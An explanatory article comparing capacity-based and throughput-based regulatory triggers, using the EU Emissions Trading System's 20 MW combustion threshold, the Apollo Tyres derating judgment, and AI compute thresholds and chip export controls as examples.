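# Installed-capacity and actual-throughput triggers in emissions trading and compute governance

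## Two ways to measure whether an operation is large enough to regulate

Many regulations cover only operations above a certain size, because each small one does little harm but still costs money to inspect. Size can mean installed capacity, which is what the equipment could do at full power, or actual throughput, which is what the equipment burned, emitted or computed over a year or a task. A trigger is the measured condition that brings an operator, site or product under a rule, so a rule can have a capacity trigger or a throughput trigger. The European Union's carbon market, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), uses a capacity trigger for most plants that burn fuel. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) have used both kinds of trigger, based on computation instead of fuel.

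The choice matters because the two measures can rank the same operations in opposite orders. Suppose a district heating network has a gas-fired backup boiler that runs for 400 hours in the winter. Its rated thermal input, the maximum rate at which it can take in fuel energy, is 50 megawatts (MW). A food factory has a gas-fired boiler rated at only 15 MW that runs continuously.

| | Backup boiler | Factory boiler |
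|---|---|---|
| Rated thermal input | 50 MW | 15 MW |
| Hours at full load in the year | 400 | 8,760 |
| Fuel energy burned | 20,000 MWh | 131,400 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide, at about 0.2 tonnes per MWh of gas | 4,000 tonnes | 26,000 tonnes |
| Capacity trigger at 20 MW | covered | not covered |
| Throughput trigger at 10,000 tonnes a year | not covered | covered |

The EU ETS uses both kinds of threshold. It applies the 20 MW threshold to most combustion plants, while its founding law, the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), exempts a commercial airline whose flights emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year. The capacity threshold covers the boiler that emits 4,000 tonnes but exempts the one that emits more than six times as much.

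### The identity that links capacity and throughput

A single equation connects the two measures:

throughput = capacity × time × load factor

The load factor is actual output divided by what the equipment would have produced at full capacity over the same time, so output equals capacity × hours × load factor by definition. For the backup boiler, 50 MW × 8,760 hours × 4.6% is about 20,000 MWh.

A capacity trigger is based on the size of the equipment, regardless of how much it runs or how much it emits per unit of energy. Capacity still lets the regulator calculate a plant's maximum emissions. A 20 MW gas plant that ran every hour of the year would emit about 35,000 tonnes, so a gas plant below a 20 MW threshold cannot emit more than that, provided the regulator has counted all its units. Capacity does not set a minimum, because even a 50 MW boiler may emit nothing.

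A throughput trigger depends only on capacity multiplied by running time, so a large boiler that runs briefly can count the same as a small one that runs all year. The drawback is that an operation's status can change from year to year. The backup boiler reaches 10,000 tonnes after 1,000 hours of running, so one hard winter could bring it under the rule and a mild one could take it out again. Nobody can be certain whether the rule will apply until the winter is over.

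### How emissions trading uses both measures

The EU ETS is a cap-and-trade system. The EU caps the total emissions of everyone the system covers and issues allowances to match, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The cap falls by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027 and by 4.4% from 2028, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate outlet Carbon Brief; in July 2026 the Commission proposed a slower decline after 2030. Companies buy about 57% of the allowances at auction, receive the rest free, and trade among themselves, so a firm that can cut emissions cheaply has a reason to do so and sell its spare allowances. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the annual compliance process. The operator monitors its emissions under a plan that the authority has approved. An accredited verifier checks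 the emissions report, and the operator submits it by 31 March. By 30 September, the operator surrenders one allowance for each tonne emitted in the previous calendar year. An operator that falls short pays 100 euros a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances.

The number of allowances an operator owes does not depend on capacity. Once the 20 MW threshold brings the backup boiler into the system, its operator surrenders 4,000 allowances, and would surrender the same number if the boiler had ten times the rating but burned the same amount of gas. In the EU ETS, the trigger that determines who is in the system is mostly a capacity test, while the obligation on those inside is based on measured emissions.

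Splitting the work this way repairs about half of the capacity test's mistakes. The backup boiler arguably did not need to be in the system, and its operator has to pay for a permit, a monitoring plan and a verifier. But it pays nothing for fuel it never burned. The factory boiler is the worse case, because an operator outside the system has no emissions report that could reveal the error. (A second carbon market, ETS2, is due to start in 2028 and will charge the suppliers of fuel to buildings, road transport and small industry, which would reach such a boiler by another route.)

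### Chips, clusters and training runs

A developer trains an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. The whole computation is called a training run. For a large model, it takes thousands of specialised chips in a computing cluster, where they are networked closely enough to work on one task. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A count of FLOP measures how much computation a developer did, as megawatt-hours measure how much fuel a boiler burned. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware can compute, and corresponds to megawatts. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a proposal for a worldwide means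 of halting large training runs, but they write the speed as "FLOPS". That spelling is common but easy to misread, because many people write "FLOPs" for the amount.

The boiler equation carries over almost unchanged. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for the computation in a training run:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. N × H is the capacity of the cluster, and utilisation is the load factor under another name. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%:

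370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The guidelines round this down to 6.5.) The developer could have reached that total with 370 chips in about six weeks or with 3,700 chips in a little over four days. The second cluster has ten times the capacity of the first, but both runs count the same under a throughput trigger.

Training runs use much less than the hardware's full capacity. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the hardware's peak, and a state-of-the-art run usually lasts two to four months. The research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, which a regulator would miss by counting chips. A regulator also cannot tell from a cluster's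 speed how its owner divides the work. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one site could complete more than 20 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. The owner could instead put everything into one much larger run, or train nothing and use the chips to serve customers.

AI rules have set thresholds for both total computation and computing speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters. Proposals for international agreements also tend to use both measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and three of the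 four that include figures limit both total computation and computing speed.

AI rules mostly lack the second measurement. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Those duties do not grow with the FLOP count as a carbon bill grows with tonnes emitted, so a model barely over the threshold brings the same list of duties as one fifty times over it. The Act allows case-by-case corrections, since a provider can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Still, the compute threshold matters far more than the 20 MW one, because no measurement later in the year will reduce the burden on a provider that the rule should not have covered.

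### Why legislators measure a stand-in at all

Regulating harm directly would be better if anyone could measure it in time. This is a mild difficulty for a boiler, since its emissions follow from the fuel it burns and its rating is an easily obtained early guide to how much it might burn. AI models present a severe difficulty because the harm may come months after training, through uses that the developer did not foresee. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures that no one has thought of, and they settle for computation as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy".

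A rule based on computation also keeps compliance costs low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they do so once or twice a year. The rule therefore affects only those companies, and compliance costs them little compared with the training itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds some practical advantages: methods for measuring computation are available, a developer can estimate the total before the model exists, and the companies that run the computing facilities may be able to check it.

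However, legislators may be measuring what is easy to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that developers can measure training computation reliably, though it may predict risk poorly, and that statistics on how people use a released model may predict risk well but are hard to collect. Usage statistics also arrive after the release, which is late if the aim is prevention. Researchers have not agreed on how far to rely on compute thresholds. The California report recommends using them, if at all, as a simple first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look. That seems right, since a crude filter does limited damage when a more exact test follows it, and it is close to how the 20 MW threshold works.

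### Four tests for a trigger

Four tests help in comparing the two kinds of trigger: timing, accuracy, verifiability and resistance to avoidance.

The choice of measure affects whether a regulator can know that an operation is over the threshold before the harm occurs. A boiler's rated capacity is known on the day it is installed, but its annual emissions are known only after the year ends. A training run falls between these cases, because the developer has to budget chips and weeks in advance and can forecast the total compute from that budget.

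Accuracy is how well the trigger separates the operations that matter from those that do not. A trigger can be inaccurate because the number it uses is wrong, and the Commission accepts estimates of training computation within a 30% margin of error. Even a correct number can be a poor guide to harm, as with the ratings of the two boilers.

A trigger is verifiable if someone other than the operator can confirm the figure. An inspector can check installed capacity by reading a boiler's rating plate or counting the chips in a data hall. Checking throughput requires records, such as fuel invoices and meter readings for a boiler or logs for a computing cluster. For AI, regulators still largely have to trust those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules provide no independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that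 a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

A threshold resists avoidance if an operator can't get below it while doing as much harm as before. For example, the owner of a 30 MW plant might try to present it as two 15 MW plants, or an AI developer might spread one training run across several sites that report separately.

Capacity triggers tend to do better on timing and verifiability, while throughput triggers tend to be more accurate. It is harder to say which type better prevents avoidance, because that depends on how the rule adds up capacity or throughput.

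### Where the comparison with emissions stops

The EU ETS prices emissions, which are themselves the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whichever boiler it came from, and tonnes add up. Once an operator has measured its throughput correctly, the authority does not need to estimate anything else or know what the heat was for. A floating-point operation does no harm in itself, and two models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each are not together as capable, or as dangerous, as one trained with 10^25. A throughput trigger therefore measures harm directly in the carbon market but only indirectly in AI. In both fields a capacity trigger is less direct than a throughput trigger, because it measures what the equipment could do rather than what it did.

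The relationship between training computation and capability also changes. Better training methods extract more capability from the same computation, and using more computation does not always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many users. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself rated it below a smaller Anthropic model at coding. GPT-5, released that summer, broke the pattern of each new GPT model being roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Capability also depends on computation used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training thresholds miss systems that become highly capable through the way people run them, though it still treats the thresholds as a useful pre-screen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About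 AI Development* (2025) predicts that the size of a training run will stop being a sufficient proxy for danger.

The computation used to train leading AI models grows much faster than boiler capacity. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for language models since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of a threshold will reach it in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold that at first covers only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones.

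The two triggers can also apply to different companies. A boiler's operator both controls the equipment and burns the fuel, so either trigger applies to the same company. Computing capacity, however, is often rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses the world's AI chips separately from who owns them, and counts research and serving finished models as well as training. A threshold on FLOP/s applies to whoever runs the cluster, while a threshold on FLOP applies to the model's developer, which may be renting the cluster.

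## How the EU carbon market counts installed capacity

Annex I of the EU ETS Directive sets out a few rules on measuring size and lists industrial activities, most with a threshold. An operator who carries out any of these activities above its threshold needs an emissions permit and owes allowances. The European Commission's quick guide for operators (2022) describes burning fuel above 20 MW as the most common activity. It also refers operators to the Commission's longer guidance on Annex I, because special rules apply to combustion. Those rules determine which megawatts count toward the threshold.

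### Drawing the boundary

The threshold applies to an installation rather than to a boiler, a building or a company. The directive defines an installation as a stationary technical unit where someone carries out a listed activity, together with any directly associated activities on the site that have a technical connection to it and could affect emissions. Two boiler houses at opposite ends of a factory therefore belong to the same installation if they feed one steam network, but probably not if they share only a car park.

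Connected parts of an installation can be some distance apart. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch power station's coal store was part of the installation, although it was about 800 metres away across a public road. The store supplied the power station, and the stored coal gave off carbon dioxide as it heated up.

An official first has to settle the site's boundary, which determines which units count toward its total capacity. An owner might try to split the site by transferring some of the boilers to another company.

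### Finding each unit's rating

The Commission's guidance defines capacity as the rate at which a plant could run 24 hours a day, regardless of how many shifts the operator works or how long the boiler ran last year. For a combustion unit, officials start with the manufacturer's figure, which is usually on the equipment's nameplate.

Capacity must be measured as the fuel energy going in, but sales literature often gives the useful energy coming out. A boiler that delivers 19 MW of heat at 90% efficiency takes in about 21 MW of fuel, so it is above the threshold even though its advertised output is below it. The gap is wider for engines. An engine that generates 8.5 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency also takes in about 21 MW.

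Some units can burn several fuels and have a different maximum input for each. Suppose a boiler can take in 18 MW on wood chips and 22 MW on gas. Since capacity means what the equipment could do, the boiler should count as 22 MW, even if the operator hardly ever burns gas.

If old equipment has no legible plate and no surviving paperwork, the guidance lets the highest fuel use on any one day substitute for the rating. A furnace that once burned 50,000 cubic metres of gas in a day, at about 10 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, took in 500 MWh, which averages 20.8 MW over 24 hours. Because this figure comes from actual throughput, it can understate the furnace's capacity but not overstate it. The furnace must be capable of at least 20.8 MW, but it may be capable of more if it never ran at full power for a whole day.

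### Adding up the units

The official lists every unit inside the boundary that burns fuel. Annex I names boilers, turbines, heaters, furnaces, kilns, ovens, dryers, engines, fuel cells and several others, and the purpose of the heat doesn't matter. The list also includes flares, which burn off gas that a plant cannot use or must get rid of quickly. Engineers size flares for emergencies, so a flare can have a very large rating and burn very little.

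Backup units normally count for the same reason. The rule adds together the ratings of all the technical units, without an exception for those that seldom run and without asking whether they ever run at the same time. A hospital with two 11 MW boilers, one of them a spare, has 22 MW installed and exceeds the threshold, though it may never take in more than 11 MW. (The answer may differ if something physically prevents the two from firing together, which is a form of derating.)

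Counting a spare boiler can seem harsh, but nobody knows in advance how long it will run. If the main boiler fails in January, the spare could burn just as much gas for the rest of the winter. To leave the spare out, the official would have to rely on the operator's promise or on a meter, and a rule that relies on a meter is no longer a pure capacity test.

Data centres can enter the carbon market through their backup generators. A diesel generator that produces 2 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency takes in 5 MW of fuel energy, so five of them count as 25 MW. The site then needs a permit, even though the generators may run for only a few hours of testing a year. The grid electricity that its chips use all day doesn't count, because any fuel used to generate it burns at a power station elsewhere.

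After listing the units, the official leaves out those rated under 3 MW. This avoids an inventory of small heaters and ovens, but the total then depends on what counts as a unit. The guidance treats a kiln as one unit however many burners it has, although Annex I lists burners beside kilns, which could suggest that each burner is a separate unit. A long brick kiln might have 60 burners of 0.4 MW each. As one unit, it adds 24 MW, enough to bring the brickworks into the market by itself. If the burners were counted separately, all 60 would fall under 3 MW and the kiln would add nothing to the total.

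The guidance works through an installation with twelve units:

| Units | Rating of each | Counted for entry | Counted once the site is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4 MW | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| One | 9 MW | 9 MW | 9 MW |
| Eight | 2 MW | 0 MW | 16 MW |
| Total | | 21 MW | 37 MW |

The four larger units add up to 21 MW, which exceeds the 20 MW threshold, so the installation is in the system. The eight small units were left out of that sum, but the permit must still cover them. Once an installation exceeds any threshold in Annex I, its permit has to include every unit that burns fuel, except those that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste. The operator must monitor the small units and surrender allowances for their emissions. If all twelve units ran for the same hours on the same fuel, the small ones would account for 43% of the allowances surrendered.

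The EU carbon market leaves out small units when deciding whether a site is covered, but charges for their emissions once it is. The two rules are compatible because counting small units involves different work at each stage. An official who has to check hundreds of sites saves a lot of work by ignoring them. An operator already in the system has to measure its fuel anyway, and one gas meter at the site entrance can cover small and large units together. Exempting small units from the charge would also give the operator a reason to move work from a 4 MW boiler to two 2 MW boilers.

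A small change in equipment can decide whether an installation is covered. If the 9 MW unit were replaced with an 8 MW one, the entry total would be exactly 20 MW. Because the total must exceed 20 MW, the installation would stay outside the market with all 36 MW of its equipment. A site with thirteen 2.9 MW boilers has 37.7 MW installed but an entry total of zero.

Those thirteen boilers could emit 66,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran without a pause, and the combustion threshold would still not apply to them. The threshold is supposed to limit a gas plant outside the system to about 35,000 tonnes a year. Few owners would choose to heat one site with thirteen small boilers, so the gap is probably smaller in practice than in theory.

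### Thresholds in tonnes per day

For many products, Annex I expresses capacity as the amount a plant can make. A glassworks is in the system if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day, and a paper mill if it can produce more than 20 tonnes. The threshold is 75 tonnes a day for ceramics and 5 tonnes a day for hydrogen. A few activities, such as making coke and ammonia, have no threshold, so even the smallest plant needs a permit.

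The 24-hour definition has more effect here, because many factories run for only part of the day. A mill that makes 15 tonnes of paper in a 16-hour working day could make 22.5 tonnes in 24 hours, so it exceeds the 20-tonne threshold even if it has never made that much in a day. Capacities for the same kind of activity within one installation are also added together, so two paper machines that can each make 12 tonnes a day count as 24 tonnes.

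Converting these thresholds into fuel shows how uneven they are. The energy figures below are rough values for ordinary plants:

| Product | Threshold per day | Fuel energy per tonne | Equivalent fuel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement clinker, in rotary kilns | 500 tonnes | 3.5 gigajoules | 20 MW |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, including the gas used as raw material | 5 tonnes | 165 gigajoules | 10 MW |
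| Ceramics (bricks) | 75 tonnes | 2.5 gigajoules | 2 MW |
| Glass | 20 tonnes | 7 gigajoules | 1.6 MW |
| Paper | 20 tonnes | 6 gigajoules | 1.4 MW |

The cement threshold happens to match the 20 MW rule. The glass and paper thresholds cover plants less than a tenth of that size, so a small glassworks can owe allowances while a food factory that burns nine times as much gas does not. The thresholds differ mostly because the EU took the tonnages from its 1996 law on industrial pollution permits, which dealt with dust, waste water and much else besides carbon dioxide. They were a convenient way to identify large factories, and nobody had chosen them to represent equal emissions.

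When a unit serves an activity with a product threshold rather than one in megawatts, Annex I gives the product threshold precedence. For example, a porcelain works might have kilns rated at 25 MW that can fire only 70 tonnes a day. On a plain reading, the kilns don't bring the works into the system, because their capacity is below the threshold of 75 tonnes a day. A separate power plant on the same site would still be subject to the 20 MW threshold, because it doesn't serve porcelain production.

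The precedence rule only determines whether an installation enters the market. If the works expanded its capacity to 80 tonnes a day, its permit would also have to cover its other fuel-burning units, however small.

### How the rule reached its present form

The 20 MW threshold has been in the directive since 2003. It was fairly strict at the time, since the 1996 pollution law covered combustion plants only above 50 MW. The first version of the EU ETS applied to "combustion installations", but governments disagreed about what those were. Some included any large plant that burned fuel, while others included only plants whose purpose was to produce electricity, heat or steam, which left out many industrial furnaces. As a result, the carbon market could cover a furnace in one country but not an identical one in another, even though both countries applied the 20 MW threshold.

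*Directive 2009/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) dealt with this by replacing the annex, and the new version governed trading from 2013. It kept the same capacity threshold but changed its reach a good deal. The entry now referred to the combustion of fuels in an installation, and a new definition of combustion made the use of the heat irrelevant. The new annex also set out the steps for adding up units, including the 3 MW exclusion and the rule that small units count again once the installation is in the system.

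Governments could also include plants below the threshold. Sweden did this for district heating, where several boiler plants in different parts of a town may feed the same pipes. It still counted each plant's capacity in the same way, but added up the capacities across the whole network and included small plants if the total exceeded 20 MW.

In 2023 the EU revised the annex again. It lowered the hydrogen threshold from 25 tonnes a day to 5 and extended it to other production methods, including electrolysis, which splits water with electricity. Electrolysis emits no carbon dioxide on site, so the operator owes no allowances for it, but being in the market makes the plant eligible for free ones. The EU also replaced the 20 MW test for gypsum products with a capacity threshold of 20 tonnes a day, and applied the 20 MW test to oil refineries, which previously had no threshold.

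Because the system counts only equipment that burns fuel, an operator that replaced some of its gas boilers with electric ones could drop below 20 MW and lose its free allowances as a result of cutting emissions. The same revision lets such an operator stay in the system until the end of the current five-year period or the next one.

The change that took effect in 2026 concerns biomass, such as wood. Under the older rule, a plant that burned only biomass was exempt from the system, even if it used fossil fuel to start up or shut down. A plant that burned a little fossil fuel in normal running lost the exemption, but its operator could profit from losing it. The EU counts emissions from qualifying biomass as zero, so the operator owed very few allowances, yet it could receive free ones for the heat it produced.

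Annex I now excludes an installation if qualifying biomass caused, on average, more than 95% of its emissions over a five-year reference period. For 2026 to 2030, the reference period is 2019 to 2023. This is a throughput test in an annex that otherwise uses capacity. Like other throughput tests, it suffers from a time lag, since a plant's status in 2030 depends partly on what it burned in 2019. But it is much harder to exploit than the earlier rule, because a token amount of gas no longer changes the result.

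The revision also ended a rule that left biomass-only units out of the thermal sum. A site with a 15 MW wood boiler and a 10 MW gas boiler used to count as 10 MW and now counts as 25 MW. This puts it above the threshold with no change in its equipment, so the market now covers it unless the wood boiler causes enough of the emissions to meet the 95% test.

### The Commission's decision to keep 20 MW

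The 2023 revision left open whether to lower the main 20 MW thresholds. Article 30 of the directive required the Commission to report by 31 July 2026 on whether lowering them from 2031 would be feasible. The Commission asked about this in a public consultation, which drew 540 responses on the review as a whole. In its impact assessment, it also examined the case for including more small installations.

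The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 17 July, rejects a lower combustion threshold as disproportionate because ETS2, the second carbon market, will cover most of the emissions concerned. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) accordingly keep the words "exceeding 20 MW" in the combustion entry. The hydrogen threshold also stays at 5 tonnes a day, with new wording to include plants that make hydrogen only as a by-product.

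The Commission's reasoning is sound on administrative grounds. A 10 MW threshold would bring many more small operators into the permit system, while the fuel suppliers that ETS2 will charge already measure what they sell.

Small plants wouldn't necessarily face the same carbon price as large ones, however. The two markets have separate caps and allowances, so the operators of a 19 MW boiler and a 21 MW boiler could pay different amounts per tonne. The larger boiler's operator may also receive free allowances. The argument also depends on ETS2 starting on schedule, and the EU has already postponed it by a year.

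Municipal waste incinerators above 20 MW have had to monitor and report their emissions since 2024, but they do not have to surrender allowances. The Commission's proposal would bring them fully into the market and replace the 20 MW threshold with a capacity of 3 tonnes of non-hazardous waste an hour. A tonne of municipal waste contains roughly 10 gigajoules of energy, so 3 tonnes an hour is about 8 MW, less than half the current threshold.

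The different treatment makes sense if it depends on whether another policy already covers the emissions. Municipal incineration releases around 40 million tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, and the European Commission notes that most member states have no dedicated policy to reduce it. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), incinerator operators would have to surrender allowances for 25% of their 2031 emissions, rising by 25 percentage points a year to the full amount for 2034. Countries that met certain conditions could keep their incinerators out of the system until 2035.

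The proposal would also lower a capacity threshold for shipping. The EU ETS currently applies to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and the Commission wants to include some types of ship down to 400. One reason it gives is fairness between ships above and below the threshold. That argument could also apply to boilers, but there the Commission gave more weight to ETS2 and the cost of permits.

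None of this is law yet. HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026), a law firm's briefing from August, notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, which the EU institutions aim to agree in the first quarter of 2027. They could reopen the 20 MW threshold, although the review clause referred to a lower figure only from 2031. For now, an official deciding whether a boiler house needs a permit still adds up the units of 3 MW or more and compares the total with 20 MW.

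## When a limit on equipment lowers its counted capacity

That total normally uses each unit's full rating. But an operator can derate a boiler, or limit it to less than its design allows. Software might hold a 12 MW boiler at 9 MW, or a locked valve might keep a spare boiler cold. Annex I does not state whether an official should then count the full rating or the limited one. The EU's Court of Justice answered this question on 16 December 2021 in *Apollo Tyres (Hungary)*, case C-575/20.

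### Three boilers in a tyre factory

Apollo Tyres has three steam boilers at its tyre plant in Hungary. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.270* (2021), a Danish case report with the full judgment and a short commentary, gives their figures. Each boiler could take in more than 12 MW of fuel at full power, but software limited them to 8.991, 8.791 and 8.962 MW. Apollo had also installed a mechanism that allowed only two of them to run at once. The plant could therefore take in at most 17.953 MW, the sum of the two larger limits.

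Apollo needed both limits to stay below 20 MW:

| | All three boilers running | Only two running |
|---|---|---|
| At full rating | more than 36 MW | more than 24 MW |
| At the software settings | 26.744 MW | 17.953 MW at most |

Hungary's minister for innovation and technology ignored both limits and in March 2020 fined Apollo 29 million forints (about 81,200 euros) for emitting greenhouse gases without a permit. Apollo challenged the fine in a Budapest court. It had gas records, daily boiler logs, a certificate of the software settings from the boiler manufacturers' representative, and an operating permit that described two boilers running together at 17.953 MW. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether limits like these should affect the total.

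### Why officials start from full capacity

The Court ruled that an official should normally add up the maximum ratings, even if the plant never runs at full power. Its most convincing reason was that if operators could move a plant in and out of the market by simply and temporarily changing how much fuel it burned, the authority would find it very hard to enforce the duties to hold a permit, report emissions and surrender allowances. A factory could then leave the market by turning its boilers down in spring and rejoin it by turning them up in November.

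A fixed figure also lets operators tell from their equipment whether the law applies to them. The Court treated this as a matter of legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know their obligations in advance.

The directive's wording supported the same result. In several languages, including Hungarian, Annex I refers to "nominal" thermal power. Engineers normally use that word for the performance a manufacturer states, or for the most a machine can sustain in normal conditions when the buyer takes delivery. Neither figure changes if the owner later runs the machine below that level. The directive also lets governments exempt backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours in each of the previous three years, and the Court inferred from this that being idle does not by itself exclude a unit from the total.

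The Court also gave a weaker reason, that counting full capacity puts more plants under the directive's obligations, which helps the environment. That is true, but it would support almost any broad reading of the threshold. The Dutch Emissions Authority (NEa) has rejected this way of thinking about its own job. *Verslag bestuursvergadering 22 december 2023* (2023), the minutes of a board meeting, records that the board disagreed with a staff memo that made it a goal to bring as many companies as possible into the market, and held that the rules determine who is covered.

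### What counts as permanent

The Court then made an exception for an operator whose capacity really has fallen below 20 MW, which must be able to argue that it no longer needs a permit. The Court based this on operators' duty to tell the authority about any significant reduction in capacity that could affect their permit. Ignoring a genuine reduction would also conflict with the directive's purpose, which is to cut emissions at low cost.

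A limit lowers the total only if it is permanent and the authority can verify both the limit and its permanence. The Court defined a limit as permanent if the operator cannot undo it without major technical work or without the authority's permission.

Either a technical or a legal obstacle is enough. Removing a boiler's burner and fuel line would probably count as a technical obstacle. A seal on a valve might count as a legal one if the operator needed the authority's permission to break it and inspectors checked it, even though an engineer could break it in a minute. The Court drew on the Commission's 2010 guidance, which accepts both physical and legal limits but requires the authority to set out the limit in an enforceable document and check it regularly.

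A unit with a qualifying limit counts at its reduced capacity, and a unit that the operator has shut down on the same terms counts as zero. The hospital with two 11 MW boilers would count as 11 MW instead of 22 MW if its manager permanently disconnected the spare and the authority could confirm this.

The operator has to provide the evidence. This seems fair, since the operator chose the limit and knows how it works, while an official would otherwise have to prove that nobody could reverse it. But an operator that misjudges the test runs a serious risk. According to the commentary in the Danish report, Apollo could have faced the directive's penalty of 100 euros a tonne without having received any free allowances. A gas plant running at 17.953 MW all year would emit about 31,000 tonnes, so the penalty would be roughly 3.1 million euros, much more than the fine that Apollo challenged.

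### What the Court left to Budapest

The Court of Justice interpreted the directive but did not decide whether Apollo's boilers met the test. The Budapest court had to do that.

The software settings look like the weakest part of Apollo's case. If a technician could raise them again from a keyboard, doing so would require no major technical work. The mechanism that blocked the third boiler might be stronger evidence, depending on how Apollo built it.

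The operating permit could matter more than either, because if it prohibited the plant from exceeding 17.953 MW, Apollo could not lawfully lift the limit without permission. However, a permit can describe how a plant runs without prohibiting it from running differently. The judgment also refers to permission from the authority that allocates carbon allowances, and the operating permit might be an air-quality permit issued by a different office.

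Apollo's gas records are evidence of throughput, but the dispute was about capacity. The records could show that the plant stayed below 20 MW, but they would look the same if Apollo had been free to use more and had chosen not to. Such records are more useful to the regulator than to Apollo, because a single reading above 17.953 MW would prove that the limit had failed.

Regulators have since applied the test. The Dutch minutes give the same two conditions for withdrawing a plant's emissions permit: the change must be permanent and verifiable. They also note that newer guidance takes the judgment into account, though the boundary of an installation remains unclear. According to the Danish commentary, the reasoning is likely to apply to other Annex I thresholds that depend on technical capacity, which would include a paper machine's daily capacity in tonnes.

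The Court has taken a similar approach to slaughterhouses under a separate law on industrial emissions. According to the law firm Stibbe (2025), it held that officials should consider physical, technical and legal limits, as well as the part of the plant or production step that most restricts the total. If a slaughter line could handle 80 tonnes of carcasses a day but the cold rooms could chill only 45, the plant's capacity would presumably be 45 tonnes. (The ruling cites *Apollo Tyres* only for the use of non-binding guidance.)

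### Chips redesigned for export limits

*Apollo Tyres* has no legal force for AI chips, but the comparison is useful because manufacturers also sell chips that do less than their designs allow. A regulator who wants to limit or count computing capacity has to decide whether to use the capacity the design allows or the capacity of the chip as sold.

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for exporting certain advanced chips to China. A chip needed one if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores 4,992.

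Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed as the A100 but a slower link to other chips. It also sold them the H800, a version of its faster H100 with the same change. The later H20 kept the fast link but had a lower computing speed.

| Chip | Link speed, gigabytes per second | Computing score at 16 bits | Above the 2022 thresholds | Above the 2023 thresholds |
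|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | no | yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | no | yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | no | no |

Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the export limit. If so, the reduction was probably permanent in the technical sense the Court described. Regulators would find it much harder to make a reduction permanent through official permission for exported chips, because American inspectors can't visit a data centre in China every year the way a Hungarian inspector can visit a tyre factory.

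An official could check the limit by connecting some A800s and measuring how quickly they exchange data. Confirming that the limit was permanent would take more work, because the official would have to understand why the chips were slower and whether anyone could restore the original speed. The export rule did not require that kind of investigation for each chip.

The United States nevertheless rewrote its thresholds in October 2023. It dropped link speed and relied on the computing score, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls without any change to the chips. The new rule also covered some chips with lower scores if they had enough computing power per square millimetre. Officials added the density test because buyers might otherwise combine many smaller chips.

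Nvidia could avoid the earlier rule by reducing a feature that mattered less than officials had hoped. The H800 had less than half the H100's link speed but the same computing speed at 16 bits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By contrast, cutting a boiler from 12 MW to 9 MW lowers its maximum emissions by a quarter, whatever its owner does with the steam. A chip regulator therefore has to ask whether the limit reduces the thing that the rule is meant to control, which the Court didn't need to ask about boilers.

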